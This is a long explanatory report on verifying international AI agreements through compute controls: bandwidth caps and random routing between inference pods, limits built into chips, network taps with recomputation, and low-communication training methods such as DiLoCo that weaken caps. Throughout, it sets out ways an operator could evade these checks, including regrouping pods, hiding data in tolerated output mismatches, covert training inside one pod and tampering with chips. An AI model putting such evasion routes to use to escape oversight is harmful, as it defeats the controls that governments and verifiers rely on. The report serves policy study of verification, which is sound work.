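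Most of the difference comes from choices about what pods are used for. If an agreement confined image-heavy work to separate pods, text pods could manage with about 100 Mb/s, and the slowdown in those pods would be ten times greater. Compressing the text and removing its formatting would allow an even lower cap. In the same year, Sarbakysh and Moskvin recommended a cap between a hundredth and a thousandth of the figure here. Because the estimates differ so much, parties that fixed a number would soon be arguing about the assumptions behind it. They would do better to agree on the permitted workloads and the method of calculation, and to recalculate when hardware changes, as the appendix recommends.

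Under the looser cap of 1 Gb/s, 6 TB of weights can enter a pod in about 13 hours, so the operator could do without the scheduled fast periods that a 1 Mb/s cap requires. But a thief who got past the other controls could copy the weights out just as quickly.

### What operators would give up

Each pod would have to become a "pure inference appliance", a machine that only accepts requests and returns answers. Lucid Computing describes this as the most burdensome requirement for developers.

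The design would affect AI agents most, because they search the web, operate browsers and run code while they work. The model may only write a request for such an action. Software outside the pod carries out the action and submits the result as a new request, which the router sends to a random pod.

Pods normally keep the intermediate data from a conversation to avoid processing earlier messages again. With random routing, the next message usually goes to a different pod, which has to receive and process the whole conversation. The traffic estimate behind the cap already includes this repetition, but the repetition also takes computing time. If an agent makes 100 tool calls while its conversation grows steadily to 100,000 tokens, the pods would process about five million tokens, fifty times as many as a single pod that kept the intermediate data. The company expects developers to comply through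 "modest reengineering", which seems optimistic for this kind of work.

Random routing can also overload one pod while others have spare capacity. A busy pod could signal the router to skip it for perhaps ten seconds, but the rules would have to limit how many pods could do this at once, since an operator could use the same feature to steer data.

Simple services such as generating text, classifying documents and ranking search results would need fewer changes, because each request already gets one answer. Research fits this pattern badly, because researchers install software as they go, examine running programs, read directly from data stores and write their own low-level code for the chips. They would have to do much of this outside the pods, along with fine-tuning and any permitted training. An operator would therefore need a second set of accelerators for research, and the verifier would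 need another way to check those.

### Training that fits in one pod

The formula applies only when the forbidden model is too big for a pod. A pod with 30.5 TB of memory could train a model of up to about 3.8 trillion weights by itself, at 8 bytes per weight. It could also fine-tune an existing model or improve one by reinforcement learning. Lucid Computing accepts that its design does not prevent any of this. It plans to address such training in a second phase, in which a verifier would record traffic and recompute samples of the work. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) recommends this approach.

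At 1 Gb/s, the cap and the router probably would not keep pods from sharing a run of this kind efficiently, although the appendix maintains that they would. When every pod holds a complete copy of the model, every pod needs the same update, so where the router sends it matters much less, and low-communication training becomes useful again. Scher and Thiergart estimated that Llama 3.1 405B would need 13.1 MB/s per pod, about a tenth of what this cap allows. A GB200 rack can compute nearly three times as fast as the 128 H100s in their estimate and would produce more traffic, but that traffic would still fit under the cap. If their assumptions about low-communication training hold, the design would barely slow a run of that size, whereas a plain cap of 1 Mb/s would slow it much more.

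This would be acceptable under an agreement that only limited models to the size of today's largest. An agreement that also aimed to stop developers from training better models of that size would need the lower cap, the second phase or both.

### Who assigns pods to routers

The design also depends on the verifier's auditors controlling which pods each router serves. If the operator controlled this, it could group its pods so that a random delivery was nearly always useful. The slowdown would then fall to between 90 and 220, or about 25 with compression, and the chip-speed correction would halve these figures. The appendix calls this the most important remaining risk and recommends that auditors assign pods to routers at random and reshuffle them periodically.

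After each shuffle, an operator that wanted its old grouping back would have to move 14 to 30 TB of training state into each pod over the capped links, which would take 30 to 70 hours. A weekly shuffle would be less of a burden than the appendix suggests, because an operator that lost 70 of the week's 168 hours would still have almost 100 left for training at the lower slowdown. Its average slowdown would be about 40, far below the claimed 350. Auditors would have to shuffle about once a day to leave no time for training in between, and each shuffle would interrupt the network that serves users.

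New training methods could also weaken the design. The appendix lists stronger compression of activations, models that pass less data between layers, and ways of combining many pod-sized models into one. It reports finding no published method of combining models that matches ordinary training of a single large one.

### Plans for a test

Lucid Computing had not built the design or tested it against attacks when it published the brief. The company also has a commercial interest in the idea because it sells verification technology and computing capacity. Nexithon Technologies' *Lucid Computing's $13M Bet* (2026) reports that Lucid raised $13 million in November 2026, partly for a cluster dedicated to AI verification.

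An independent test would therefore be especially valuable, and the company has planned one. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes an 18-month project at a government-funded research institute. Engineers will equip two eight-H100 servers with a traffic shaper, randomised routing, and devices that check the chips' identity and measure their power use. The institute will design the attacks without showing them to the company beforehand, and the partners have committed to publishing failures as well as successes. To pass, the system must, among other things, detect traffic above the approved thresholds.

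The project has not yet reported results. Its first stage can show whether an attacker gets data past the shaper or falsifies its measurements, but not how much random routing slows training. This is because a random delivery reaches the right server half the time when there are only two, whereas the formula assumes at least 100 pods behind each router. Lucid Computing acknowledges that sixteen GPUs are not a frontier cluster and that nobody has worked out how to scale from two servers to a hundred thousand accelerators.

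## The case for building the limit into the chip

Slow switches, traffic shapers and routers are installed in the facility, and an operator that expels its inspectors can remove them. A limit built into the accelerator would be much harder to remove and would go wherever the chip goes, including to undeclared sites. These advantages matter most to a government that expects an agreement to break down or chips to be smuggled.

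Manufacturers might also avoid some new export controls. O'Gara and colleagues argue that a government has less reason to ban the sale of a chip if it can be confident about how buyers will use it. They doubt this would be enough to lift existing controls, since governments would want extremely high confidence first, but they think it could keep the controls from spreading to more countries.

### The fixed set and the adjustable cap

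An early version of the idea came from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls. In an October 2023 rule, BIS (2023) asked the public for technical ways to exempt some AI chips from those controls. Its example was a product with up to 256 accelerators that could exchange data quickly with one another but could not send or receive data outside the group at more than 1 GB/s. BIS thought capping data flow in one direction might be enough, since training needs both. A buyer could still train small and medium-sized models.

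In 2024, Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, named such a group of chips a "fixed set". O'Gara and colleagues, who include Kulp, compare it with a looser form, the adjustable cap. A fixed set keeps its original chips. Under an adjustable cap, chips can join different groups, but a regulator limits how many can connect, or their total bandwidth, and can change the limit for a particular owner.

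The example from BIS shows why a government might want to change the figure. By Scher and Thiergart's numbers for Llama 3.1 405B, sending a full gradient at 1 GB/s would take 13.5 minutes after every six-second step. Sixty-four pods of 256 chips linked this way would train more slowly than one pod alone. But if the pods exchanged updates only once every 100 steps, the run would take 1.3 to 2.3 times as long as normal, depending on how much of the exchange overlapped with other work. Compressing the updates a hundredfold, which Scher and Thiergart also allow for, would remove nearly all the remaining delay. A 1 GB/s limit fixed in a chip's circuits in 2023 would have stopped the standard training methods of the time but done little against low-communication training.

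### How a chip would recognise its partners

Either form requires a chip to identify the devices at the other end of its links. In the factory, each chip would receive a private key, a secret number that it keeps in a part built to resist tampering (the "root of trust"). The chip uses this key to sign messages, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature without learning the private key.

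For a fixed set, whoever assembles the pod would give each chip the public keys of all the other members. When two chips connect, each signs a message and checks the other's signature against its list of keys. If the signatures match, the link runs at full speed. Otherwise, the chip refuses the connection or limits it to the slow rate for outside traffic. The chips would also test for unauthorised changes, such as altered firmware (the software built into a device), and stop working if they found any.

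Under an adjustable cap, a chip would accept any partner with a valid identity until it reached the permitted number. It would periodically check for a new figure from the regulator and slow or close links if the figure had fallen. O'Gara and colleagues describe this as a cap on the number of partners per chip, which does not by itself limit the size of the cluster. Data can pass from neighbour to neighbour, so chips with only a few partners each can still form a very large group. Some component therefore has to track the size of the whole group, but network cards and switches usually have information only about the devices directly attached to them.

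Encryption could solve this problem. If each chip encrypted everything it sent, only chips with the right key could read the data, so moving a cable after the identity check would achieve nothing. Whoever issued the keys would decide how many chips could work together. NVIDIA's H100 already has circuits that encrypt its traffic with the server's main processor, but its direct links to other GPUs would need such circuits too. O'Gara and colleagues think later chips may have them anyway, because they would help customers keep their models and data secret. Chips without them could instead repeat the identity check at random moments, which would be less secure.

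A separate device could do this work. In *Part II* of a report on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", Petrie and Aarne (2025) propose placing a secure processor beside the accelerator and sealing both in a protective enclosure. In their most robust design, the secure processor sits between the accelerator and the network, perhaps in place of the ordinary network card. It can then encrypt outgoing data for permitted partners only, and the verifier does not need to trust anything that happens inside the accelerator. Their rough guess is that a cost increase becomes a significant burden at 1–2 per cent in ordinary circumstances, 5 per cent if regulations require the device, and 20 per cent if it has high-level support.

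Repairs would be awkward, particularly for a fixed set, because a replacement chip would not be on the list. At the failure rate that Meta's engineers expect for 100,000 GPUs, a pod of 128 would have a failure about every ten days. Not every failure requires a new chip, but when one does, someone would need the authority to add it to the list. O'Gara and colleagues leave open how to do this securely.

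### What the chip adds to the building

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) distinguishes external infrastructure limits, such as slow cables and gaps between pods, from intrinsic limits in a chip's circuits or firmware. It predicts that external limits would be quicker to introduce and intrinsic limits more robust. A secure processor added to existing chips falls between the two.

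| | Equipment in the building | Secure processor added to existing chips | Limit built into new chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development time | under 1 year (Scher and Thiergart) | under 2 years for one version (Scher and Thiergart) | 1–4 years for all leading designs (Petrie and Aarne) |
| Chips already sold | covered at known sites | covered once someone fits the device | not covered |
| Need to know where chips are | always | for fitting, and for later inspections | only if inspectors must look for tampering |
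| Removal by the operator | easy once inspectors leave | harder, depending on the enclosure | hardest |
| Changing the limit | new settings or equipment | authorised update | authorised update, or impossible if fixed in the circuits |

The advantages in the last column depend heavily on how well the chip resists tampering. A tamper-evident device shows lasting signs if someone has opened or altered it. A tamper-responsive device disables the accelerator before an attacker can bypass the limit. Petrie and Aarne consider tamper evidence sufficient for verification, because a state could not alter large numbers of devices unnoticed. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024), a think tank in Washington, similarly recommends tamper-evident chips for the first generation where occasional inspections are possible, followed by more tamper-resistant designs that would make inspections less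 necessary. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a survey of 20 mechanisms, Ansari (2026) also argues for tamper evidence, drawing an analogy with nuclear inspections and rejecting absolute protection as the wrong standard.

Relying on tamper evidence gives up much of what made the chip attractive. A broken seal is useful only if an inspector sees it, so the verifier still has to know where the chips are and be able to visit them. If a state leaves the agreement and expels the inspectors, tamper evidence no longer deters it, and the limit lasts only as long as it takes to break into the chips. Scher and Thiergart accept that a verifier would not need to locate chips that are hardened against this kind of attack. Petrie and Aarne likewise say that a promise about future use requires hardware that can disable itself. A chip-level limit therefore outlasts an agreement only if engineers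 can meet this harder standard.

A cluster limit is also vulnerable to the compromise of a few devices. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a small number might be enough to carry combined gradients between otherwise separate pods. If each chip's own calculations were capped instead, an attacker would have to defeat the protection on every chip in the run.

NVIDIA opposes the whole approach. Its *No Backdoors No Kill Switches No Spyware* describes built-in controls as a gift to hackers and hostile actors, and predicts they would damage trust in American technology. It mainly objects to hardware that lets someone disable a GPU remotely, which a fixed set does not need. The objection is stronger against an adjustable cap, because anyone who stole the regulator's credentials might be able to change the limit on many chips. It also applies to hardware that disables itself, since a false alarm could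 destroy an expensive accelerator. O'Gara and colleagues leave open whether a regulator could adjust limits remotely without making them easy to bypass. NVIDIA's position also matters in practice, because nobody can add a limit to its chips' circuits without its help.

### The wait for new chips

Petrie and Aarne estimate that a built-in limit would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to matter, counting from the day the manufacturer starts work. That includes one to four years to add the limit to all leading designs and, based on Epoch AI's data on installed NVIDIA chips, another 2.7 to 3.9 years before the previous generation is no longer useful for frontier development. If work started in January 2027, older chips would lose their importance sometime between late 2030 and late 2034. Ansari cites a similar estimate by Aarne and colleagues for chip-level mechanisms in general, of 18 months to four years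 for development and four more years for wide deployment.

Petrie and Aarne's estimate assumes that companies' chip purchases will keep growing rapidly. Older chips become unimportant because newer ones vastly outnumber and outperform them, and Petrie and Aarne note that slower growth would lengthen the wait. An agreement to restrain AI development could easily slow that growth and so delay the hardware meant to enforce it. The older chips would also still work. A state could set some aside for a secret training run, so the verifier would have to find them and limit them by other means.

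The best argument for starting with the building is that a government can slow the links between accelerators that are already installed, whoever made them, and that the technology is closer to ready than limits in the chip. Ansari rates external limits on cluster size as "near-term", meaning they need engineering but no fundamental research. Limits on networking in the chip itself get the lowest rating, "speculative", which is for concepts without a clear path to a working version. No chip had such a limit when Ansari's survey appeared in April 2026, two and a half years after the question from BIS.

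Adding a secure processor to existing accelerators would be quicker than building one into new chips. Petrie and Aarne think this could be especially important for countries that are not allowed to buy NVIDIA's newest chips. But an attacker could separate an added processor from the accelerator more easily than one inside the chip, so the enclosure would have to be strong. Changing the firmware could be quicker still, but it would require the manufacturer's approval, and a physical attack can defeat the protections that firmware relies on.

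*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) also favours adding new, narrow-purpose verification devices to data centres. The devices would work alongside a data centre that all parties had checked and that could run computations without revealing private information. With serious effort, such a scheme appears possible within a few years. That is slower than changing switches and cables, but it would not require replacing the world's accelerators.

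### Whether rivals would trust each other's chips

For an agreement between the United States and China, the origin of the chips could be a greater obstacle than the delay. China would need assurance that a secure processor in an American-designed chip enforced only the agreed limit, and could not be used to spy on the chip's owner or shut down a data centre in a crisis. The United States would need assurance that Chinese chips had no hidden exception to the limit. Al Ramiah and colleagues, discussing secure processors that cap a chip's total calculations, say enforcement works only if all parties trust both the processor and its enclosure.

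Petrie and Aarne respond with an open design that outsiders can audit. The secure processor would accept a new rule only if enough of the designated parties had approved it. But openness conflicts with security, because building a limit deep into a chip's circuits makes it hard for outside auditors to check as well as for attackers to disable. Petrie and Aarne suggest confining the limit to a separate block of the chip with a published design. The parties would still have to confirm that the delivered chips matched that design.

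Networking equipment avoids much of this problem. If each government supplies its own device, as in Lucid Computing's design with two traffic shapers, the stricter limit applies even if one device is rigged. Neither government has to let the other install anything inside its accelerators or trust the other's device to enforce the cap.

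## The case for recording traffic as well as limiting it

A bandwidth cap limits how much data a pod exchanges but does not show the verifier what the data contains. Sarbakysh and Moskvin, who favour caps, concede that a cap cannot reveal which of two models a pod is serving. This matters little if an agreement only bans large training runs, but governments may also want rules about particular models, such as a requirement to test each new one for dangerous abilities before wide release. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists nine possible rules of this kind. Checking them is mostly a matter of finding out what models, data and code the chips used.

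The essay *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* goes further, arguing that broad totals, such as the split between training and inference, are "not sufficient against covert AI development or deployment". The claim seems too strong for very large runs, which slow links can rule out by themselves. It is more convincing for smaller violations, such as serving a forbidden model or training a small one inside a capped pod.

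Network taps, which copy or fingerprint the data on a link, could expose some of these.

### From declaration to recomputation

The operator first declares which models, code and data its chips are using. Taps then turn the passing traffic into hashes, which are short fingerprints calculated from data. The same data always gives the same hash, altered data almost certainly gives a different one, and nobody can work out the data from its hash. Each tap adds the time, signs the record so that any change can be detected, and sends it to the verifier, while the operator keeps the data.

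Later, the verifier picks hashes at random, and the operator has to produce the data behind them. The data goes to a secured computing facility with no outside connections, where the verifier's staff cannot read it. Machines there confirm that the data matches the hashes and then repeat the work. For inference, they run the recorded prompts through the declared model and compare the answers. For training, they start from one saved copy of the model, repeat the steps up to the next saved copy and compare the results. The verifier may learn only whether the sample passed. Cankaya recommends random samples because repeating everything would cost too much.

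Matching results do not prove that a training run took place as declared, since an operator might invent a record that passes the check. To make this harder, Baker and colleagues suggest that the parties require random starting weights and a random order for the training data, and that the facility test whether each saved model remembers the text it saw most recently. Researchers have done few experiments on these measures, and someone may find a forgery that defeats them.

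Taps would also be only part of a larger scheme. Baker and colleagues divide verification into four tasks: confirming that declared work happened as described, confirming that it followed the rules, ruling out undeclared work in known data centres, and ruling out hidden data centres. Taps help with the first and third. To rule out hidden data centres, a verifier would need other measures, such as tracking chips from the factory onwards.

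The full scheme has six layers, each meant to cover all four tasks by itself. Three are technical: security features in the chips, network taps, and sensors that measure signs of activity such as power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. These need little new technology, but their reliability depends on how well the people involved can keep a secret. The technical layers could give more precise evidence, but Baker and colleagues expect operators could get round them until engineers make substantial progress.

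### Taps at the edge of the site

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes putting taps where the data centre's network meets the outside world. Instructions must enter and results must leave there, provided that physical security rules out any other connection.

The gateway lets rivals work together without trusting each other's chips. An optical splitter gives the operator a copy of everything that goes to the verifier, so the operator can recalculate the hashes and confirm that no secrets leave with them. The verifier worries that the operator might hide messages in the timing of the traffic or in the headers around each piece of data. The gateway therefore releases data on a fixed schedule and overwrites the parts of the headers that the operator could otherwise choose freely. Where this requires random numbers, each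 side contributes its own and commits to them before seeing the other's, so neither can control the outcome.

The parts for the taps would be cheap. On the blog nacicankaya, Cankaya estimates that a data centre with 200,000 GPUs sends out about 600 Gb/s when it serves users at full capacity. Even after multiplying this by 100 to allow for other traffic, Cankaya puts the parts at only about $885,000. Most of that pays for 150 FPGAs, chips that engineers can reconfigure for a single task such as hashing. xAI's Colossus 1, a data centre of about that size, cost around $9.3 billion. The parts would add about 0.01 per cent to that, or less if the real traffic is lower.

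Taps at the edge make it harder to get the results of undeclared work out, though they do not stop chips from doing that work. The largest remaining gap is in the model's answers, because repeated calculations can differ slightly and the verifier has to tolerate small mismatches. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that an operator could use this tolerance to hide about 0.1 bits in each token. If 200,000 GPUs each produced 2,000 tokens per second, the hidden data would total 40 Mb/s, enough to carry a 1 TB model out of the building in under three days.

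This leak is serious for anyone worried about theft, but small compared with what a cap alone allows. At the same rate, a pod of 128 chips could hide about 26 kb/s. A 1 Mb/s cap with no tap lets that pod send 39 times as much undeclared data. With taps at the exits of capped pods, and a verifier repeating enough samples to make cheating risky, the pods would have far less bandwidth for secretly exchanging gradients. The gateway does not control hidden messages in incoming data, but training needs traffic in both directions.

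### Taps between the chips

Taps inside the data centre can record the computation more directly. Traffic to and from storage shows which models and datasets the chips load and when they save a copy of a model. Links between chips carry gradients and activations, which are so specific to one calculation that a small sample can identify it.

The volume of this traffic is too large to store in full. A link carrying 100 GB/s would fill a 1 TB drive in ten seconds. The proposal on nacicankaya would put a splitter on every optical link between groups of 256 GPUs, and a selector would connect one link at a time, at random, to a recorder. The operator would not know which link the recorder was reading. If the recorder kept 0.01 per cent of the traffic from a standard training run on the scale of Llama 3.1 405B, it would capture about 80 MB of gradient data from each copy of the model at every step.

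Low-communication training would produce much less traffic. With the 10,000-fold saving that Scher and Thiergart allow for, the average would be about 0.8 MB per copy every ten minutes, but this would still add up to about 6 GB per copy over 54 days. Sampling could therefore expose training that a cap would only slow down, as long as the operator could not predict what would be sampled.

The choice between passive and active taps depends mainly on how much delay a link can tolerate. A passive tap is an optical splitter that diverts perhaps 5 or 10 per cent of the light and adds practically no delay. An active tap receives and retransmits the signal, which takes time but lets it clean up headers and timing. At the edge of the site, a short delay is negligible because a model typically takes 10 to 100 milliseconds to produce each token. Between chips, the same delay could hold up the whole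 calculation, so passive taps are better there.

Even a passive tap weakens the signal, and nacicankaya concludes from Meta's records of its optical equipment that diverting 10 per cent of the light would measurably increase failures across a large fleet. Many short links also use a cheaper type of fibre that has almost no signal to spare. The operator would have to replace the transceivers (which convert electrical signals to light) on those links, and this accounts for much of the range in the cost estimates.

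Copper is harder to tap than fibre because nobody can passively split an electrical signal at these speeds. A device has to read the whole signal, correct the distortion from the cable and retransmit the signal, which adds at least 60 nanoseconds each time with current parts. The switch could instead copy some of the data that passes through it, but only its manufacturer can add that function. Either approach would need at least a year of preparation before production.

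NVIDIA's 72-GPU racks use copper for their internal links, and its planned racks are much larger. According to nacicankaya, one of the planned racks could by itself train a model that counted as frontier in April 2026, and no optical tap outside the rack would record the gradients. Google's pods of more than 9,000 chips use optical links, but the light travels both ways along the same fibre, which leaves little signal for a splitter. Like caps between pods, taps between pods therefore miss training done inside a single pod.

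| Location | What a tap would record | Share of traffic | Parts, as a share of the data centre's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge of the site | prompts, answers and commands | all | under 0.01% |
| Links to storage | models and datasets loaded, copies saved | all, as hashes | 0.3–0.5% |
| Optical links between chips | gradients, activations | random samples | 0.2–1.5% |
| Copper links inside a rack | the same, in finer detail | random samples, if at all | no estimate |

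These estimates leave out the physical security needed to stop an operator from routing traffic around the taps. Supply could also be a problem, because a world stock equivalent to 15 million H100s would need about 58,600 selectors at one for every 256 GPUs. Manufacturers made about 10,000 such devices in 2023, and the market research firm LightCounting expects them to make more than 50,000 in 2029. nacicankaya therefore recommends starting at the edge of the site, adding the storage links within about a year, and adding the links between chips over several years.

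### Repeating the work without exposing it

A hash matches only if every bit is the same, but AI calculations do not always come out the same twice. Chips round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. However, Cankaya and colleagues cite experiments in which inference was exactly repeatable when the type of hardware, the software and the number of requests processed together stayed the same. DeepSeek has released software that keeps results identical even when the number of requests changes, apparently with little loss of speed.

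The most exact check uses the same type of chip as the operator, but a chip from a rival state might contain a hidden function that falsifies the result. An expert interviewed by Baker and colleagues estimated that imitating an AI chip on other hardware would cost around 10,000 times as much as running the chip itself, so a verifier could do this only for tiny samples. Cankaya's *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III* describes a compromise in which the verifier isolates a copy of the operator's system, taps its connections and makes rougher checks on its own machine, which works only if the taps are trustworthy.

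Recomputation also brings together the data an operator most wants to protect, namely its weights, code and users' conversations. Lucid Computing's own design needs no access to any of this data, which Lucid considers the design's most important advantage. Baker and colleagues propose making the recomputation facility acceptable to both sides by having the verifier supply and run the machines while the operator guards the room and controls what leaves it. Operators would also have to store users' conversations for possible checks, which the law may not always allow.

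Encryption makes taps less useful. NVIDIA is moving towards encrypted links between chips, with keys that even the data centre's operator cannot read. A tap on such a link would record data that nobody could later decrypt. O'Gara and colleagues want to use the same kind of encryption to enforce a limit inside the chip, so governments that planned to use both taps and encryption would have to decide early who could recover the keys.

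### What engineers have built

Stock exchanges already use similar equipment. The German exchange operator Deutsche Börse has installed dozens of FPGA devices that copy and timestamp trading traffic, on a market where traders have reasons to hide what they do. Cankaya and colleagues have only simulated their gateway, in software that handled about 39 Mb/s. They expect a hardware demonstration to take a small team a few months.

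Sarbakysh and Moskvin credit two companies, Ulyssean in 2025 and Amodo in 2026, with prototypes that use physical taps, but give no results for either prototype. Entrepreneur First, a start-up investor, lists Ulyssean as a company founded in 2025 that makes software and hardware for AI data centres. Amodo, an engineering firm that has also built a bandwidth limiter, has published detailed results for one stage of a tap.

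Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing* describes an attempt to hash traffic at 400 Gb/s. The engineers generated artificial traffic on one server and hashed it on another with 32 processor cores. The second server kept up when each packet held 1,500 bytes or more, but not when packets were much smaller. An operator would need one such server for every link, which would take up a lot of space. A specialised network processor, NVIDIA's BlueField-3, reached only about 162 Gb/s. FPGAs would probably be smaller than servers, but Amodo Design left them for later work. The low cost estimates for taps assume FPGAs, so these tests do not yet support those estimates.

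The results also show a trade-off between speed and trust. The two fastest methods use a secret key, and only someone with the key can calculate or check a fingerprint. In the gateway that Cankaya and colleagues propose, the operator has to recalculate the hashes to make sure that no secrets are leaving, so it would need the key. But an operator with the key might be able to make false data match the record. BLAKE3, the only method tested that needs no key, kept up only with packets of 9,000 bytes. AI data centres often use packets that large, but a verifier could not count on an operator to do so.

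### Why caps would come first

Lucid Computing calls its combination of capped pods and random routing a "phase-1 milestone" on the way to taps with recomputation. It accepts that taps could give stronger guarantees if they worked. But a cap needs only standard network equipment, while recomputation needs extra chips, secure facilities and changes to developers' software to make results repeatable. If governments wanted to slow AI development quickly, they could install caps while engineers were still working on taps and recomputation.

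Caps would also make the later stage easier. A pod limited to 1 Mb/s can send at most 10.8 GB a day, so an operator with 100,000 chips in pods of 128 would have to keep only about 8.4 TB of outgoing data a day. The verifier could then have a complete record rather than samples. Taps would be especially useful during the scheduled fast periods, when a pod loads a model at up to 400 Gb/s. By comparing hashes, the verifier could check that the incoming data was an approved model and not a set of gradients.

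Taps could collect hashes from the first day of an agreement, and the operator could keep the matching data until a facility was ready to check it by recomputation. Baker and colleagues similarly suggest that a verifier could store programs until it had better ways to analyse them. An operator would then have to consider that a violation might be discovered years later.

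## The case that cluster limits are losing their force

A bandwidth cap works because training needs far more communication than inference, and sceptics argue that this difference is shrinking. Supporters of cluster limits partly agree. Scher and Thiergart list advances in distributed training and in algorithms among the core difficulties of verifying any AI agreement. Al Ramiah and colleagues, who want governments to be able to halt large training runs worldwide, expect new techniques to soon make any fixed threshold outdated.

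Governments like AI training to happen in large clusters because these are easy to find and belong to only a few companies. According to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), this arrangement could end if large companies train one model across several distant sites, or if volunteers train one over the internet with nobody in control. Epoch AI warns in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) that many proposals for regulating AI depend on models trained over the internet staying far behind the largest models.

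### How DiLoCo works

The best-known method is DiLoCo ("distributed low-communication"), which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023. As in ordinary data parallelism, several groups of chips each hold a complete copy of the model. But each group trains on its own data for many steps without contacting the others, rather than combining gradients after every step. It then subtracts its new weights from its starting weights to get the outer gradient, which shows how far and in which direction each weight has moved. The groups average their outer gradients, use the average to update the starting weights, and all continue from the updated model.

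Δ = (1/M) · Σ (θ_start − θ_m)

θ_new = OuterOpt(θ_start, Δ)

Here M is the number of groups, θ_start is the shared weights at the start of the round, and θ_m is group m's weights at the end. OuterOpt is the rule for applying the average. The simplest rule subtracts Δ from the starting weights, which gives the plain average of the groups' models. DiLoCo adds momentum, which carries over some of the change from earlier rounds and improves the model considerably.

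An outer gradient has one number for every weight, so it is as large as an ordinary gradient, but the groups send it less often. If they exchange updates every 100 steps instead of every step, they send a hundredth of the data. The original experiments went up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality. Quality falls because the method is not equivalent to ordinary training, since each group spends most of a round working from weights that don't yet include the other groups' corrections.

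Plain DiLoCo still sends data for the whole model at once, and the chips sit idle while it travels. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) makes three changes. The groups of chips exchange a few layers at a time, in turn, which spreads out the traffic. They keep training during each exchange. They also send each number in four bits, although they still calculate in higher precision.

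In the main test, two groups trained a model with 1 billion weights on 250 billion tokens. Streaming DiLoCo reached the same loss (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) as ordinary training, and the groups exchanged 11 TB instead of 4,418 TB, a 400-fold reduction. Douillard and colleagues calculate that with a 1 Gb/s link, the run would take 8.75 hours instead of 1,097. Their experiments used models of 35 million to 4 billion weights. They also estimate that a model of 100 billion weights would need 1 to 5 Gb/s instead of about 300, based on a simulation of how long the chips would wait. Nobody trained that model, so its quality is untested.

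Two later studies support DiLoCo for somewhat larger models. In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) fitted formulas to smaller runs and used them to predict results for models with 4 and 10 billion weights. The predictions held, and DiLoCo reached a lower loss than ordinary training with less than a hundredth of the communication.

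*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Google's Decoupled DiLoCo Team, 2026) removed the need for groups to keep pace with one another. A central server collects updates from whichever groups are ready, so a failed or slow group does not hold up the rest. With eight groups, a model of 5 billion weights trained on a trillion tokens scored 69.8 per cent on text tests, compared with 70.1 per cent for ordinary training. Results were also about equal at 9 billion weights.

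### The largest runs over slow links

Google has also used the method between distant sites. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports training a 12-billion-weight model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 Gb/s, more than 20 times faster than conventional methods did. The paper calls that comparison "somewhat contrived" because a company planning a large conventional run would reserve much more bandwidth. The experiment does show that the exchanges can happen entirely while the chips are calculating.

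The largest run in this literature took place over the internet. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, trained a model of 72 billion weights on 1.1 trillion tokens. Anyone with eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs could join, and on average about 17 groups contributed to each round. The groups exchanged updates every 30 steps. Each group sent only the 64 largest changes out of every 4,096 and used two bits for each value, which made each update 146 times smaller. It stored whatever it left out and added it to later updates, a technique called error feedback.

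Error feedback seems to matter a great deal at this level of compression. When the Decoupled DiLoCo Team reduced every value to two bits without it, the loss rose by 32 per cent. The loss rose by 83 per cent at one bit and barely changed at four bits.

Covenant-72B scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Meta's Llama 2 70B, trained conventionally on nearly twice as many tokens, scored 65.6. Covenant-72B scored lower than Llama on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, with 80.6 per cent to 84.3. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that these comparisons are not fully controlled, since the models learned from different data. Llama 2 also dates from 2023, and developers have since become much better at choosing training data. The results make a serious loss of quality unlikely, but they could easily hide a small one.

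Other training runs over the internet have done less well. A checkpoint of Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model trained on 1.2 trillion tokens with a different compression method, scored 24.2 per cent on MMLU, about the same as guessing.

| Run | Weights | Tokens | Groups and links | Compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Streaming DiLoCo (2025) | 1 billion | 250 billion | 2 groups | same loss, 400 times less data |
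| Decoupled DiLoCo (2026) | 5 billion | 1 trillion | 8 groups | 69.8% against 70.1% on text tests |
| Decoupled DiLoCo between sites (2026) | 12 billion | not given | 8 groups, 2–5 Gb/s | speed compared, not quality |
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | up to 14 groups of 8 H100s, internet | no matched run |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | about 17 groups of 8 B200s, 500 Mb/s in and 110 Mb/s out | similar to older models, not fully controlled |
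| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 330 computers, mostly home GPUs, internet | slightly worse loss, 63% of the efficiency |

Training Covenant-72B over the internet took about 4.8 × 10²³ operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token. That is about a two-hundredth of the 10²⁶ threshold in the 2023 US executive order, but about half of the 10²⁴ at which the draft treaty on superintelligence would prohibit training. Such training is therefore already close to the strictest proposed threshold.

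### What these runs imply for a capped pod

Seventeen groups of eight make 136 GPUs, roughly the number in a single pod in Scher and Thiergart's example. INTELLECT-1 used at most 112. One capped pod could therefore have carried out either run without sending gradients outside the pod. The runs show that the training method works over ordinary internet links, but neither tested what a cap is supposed to prevent, which is a hundred pods of 128 chips training a model together.

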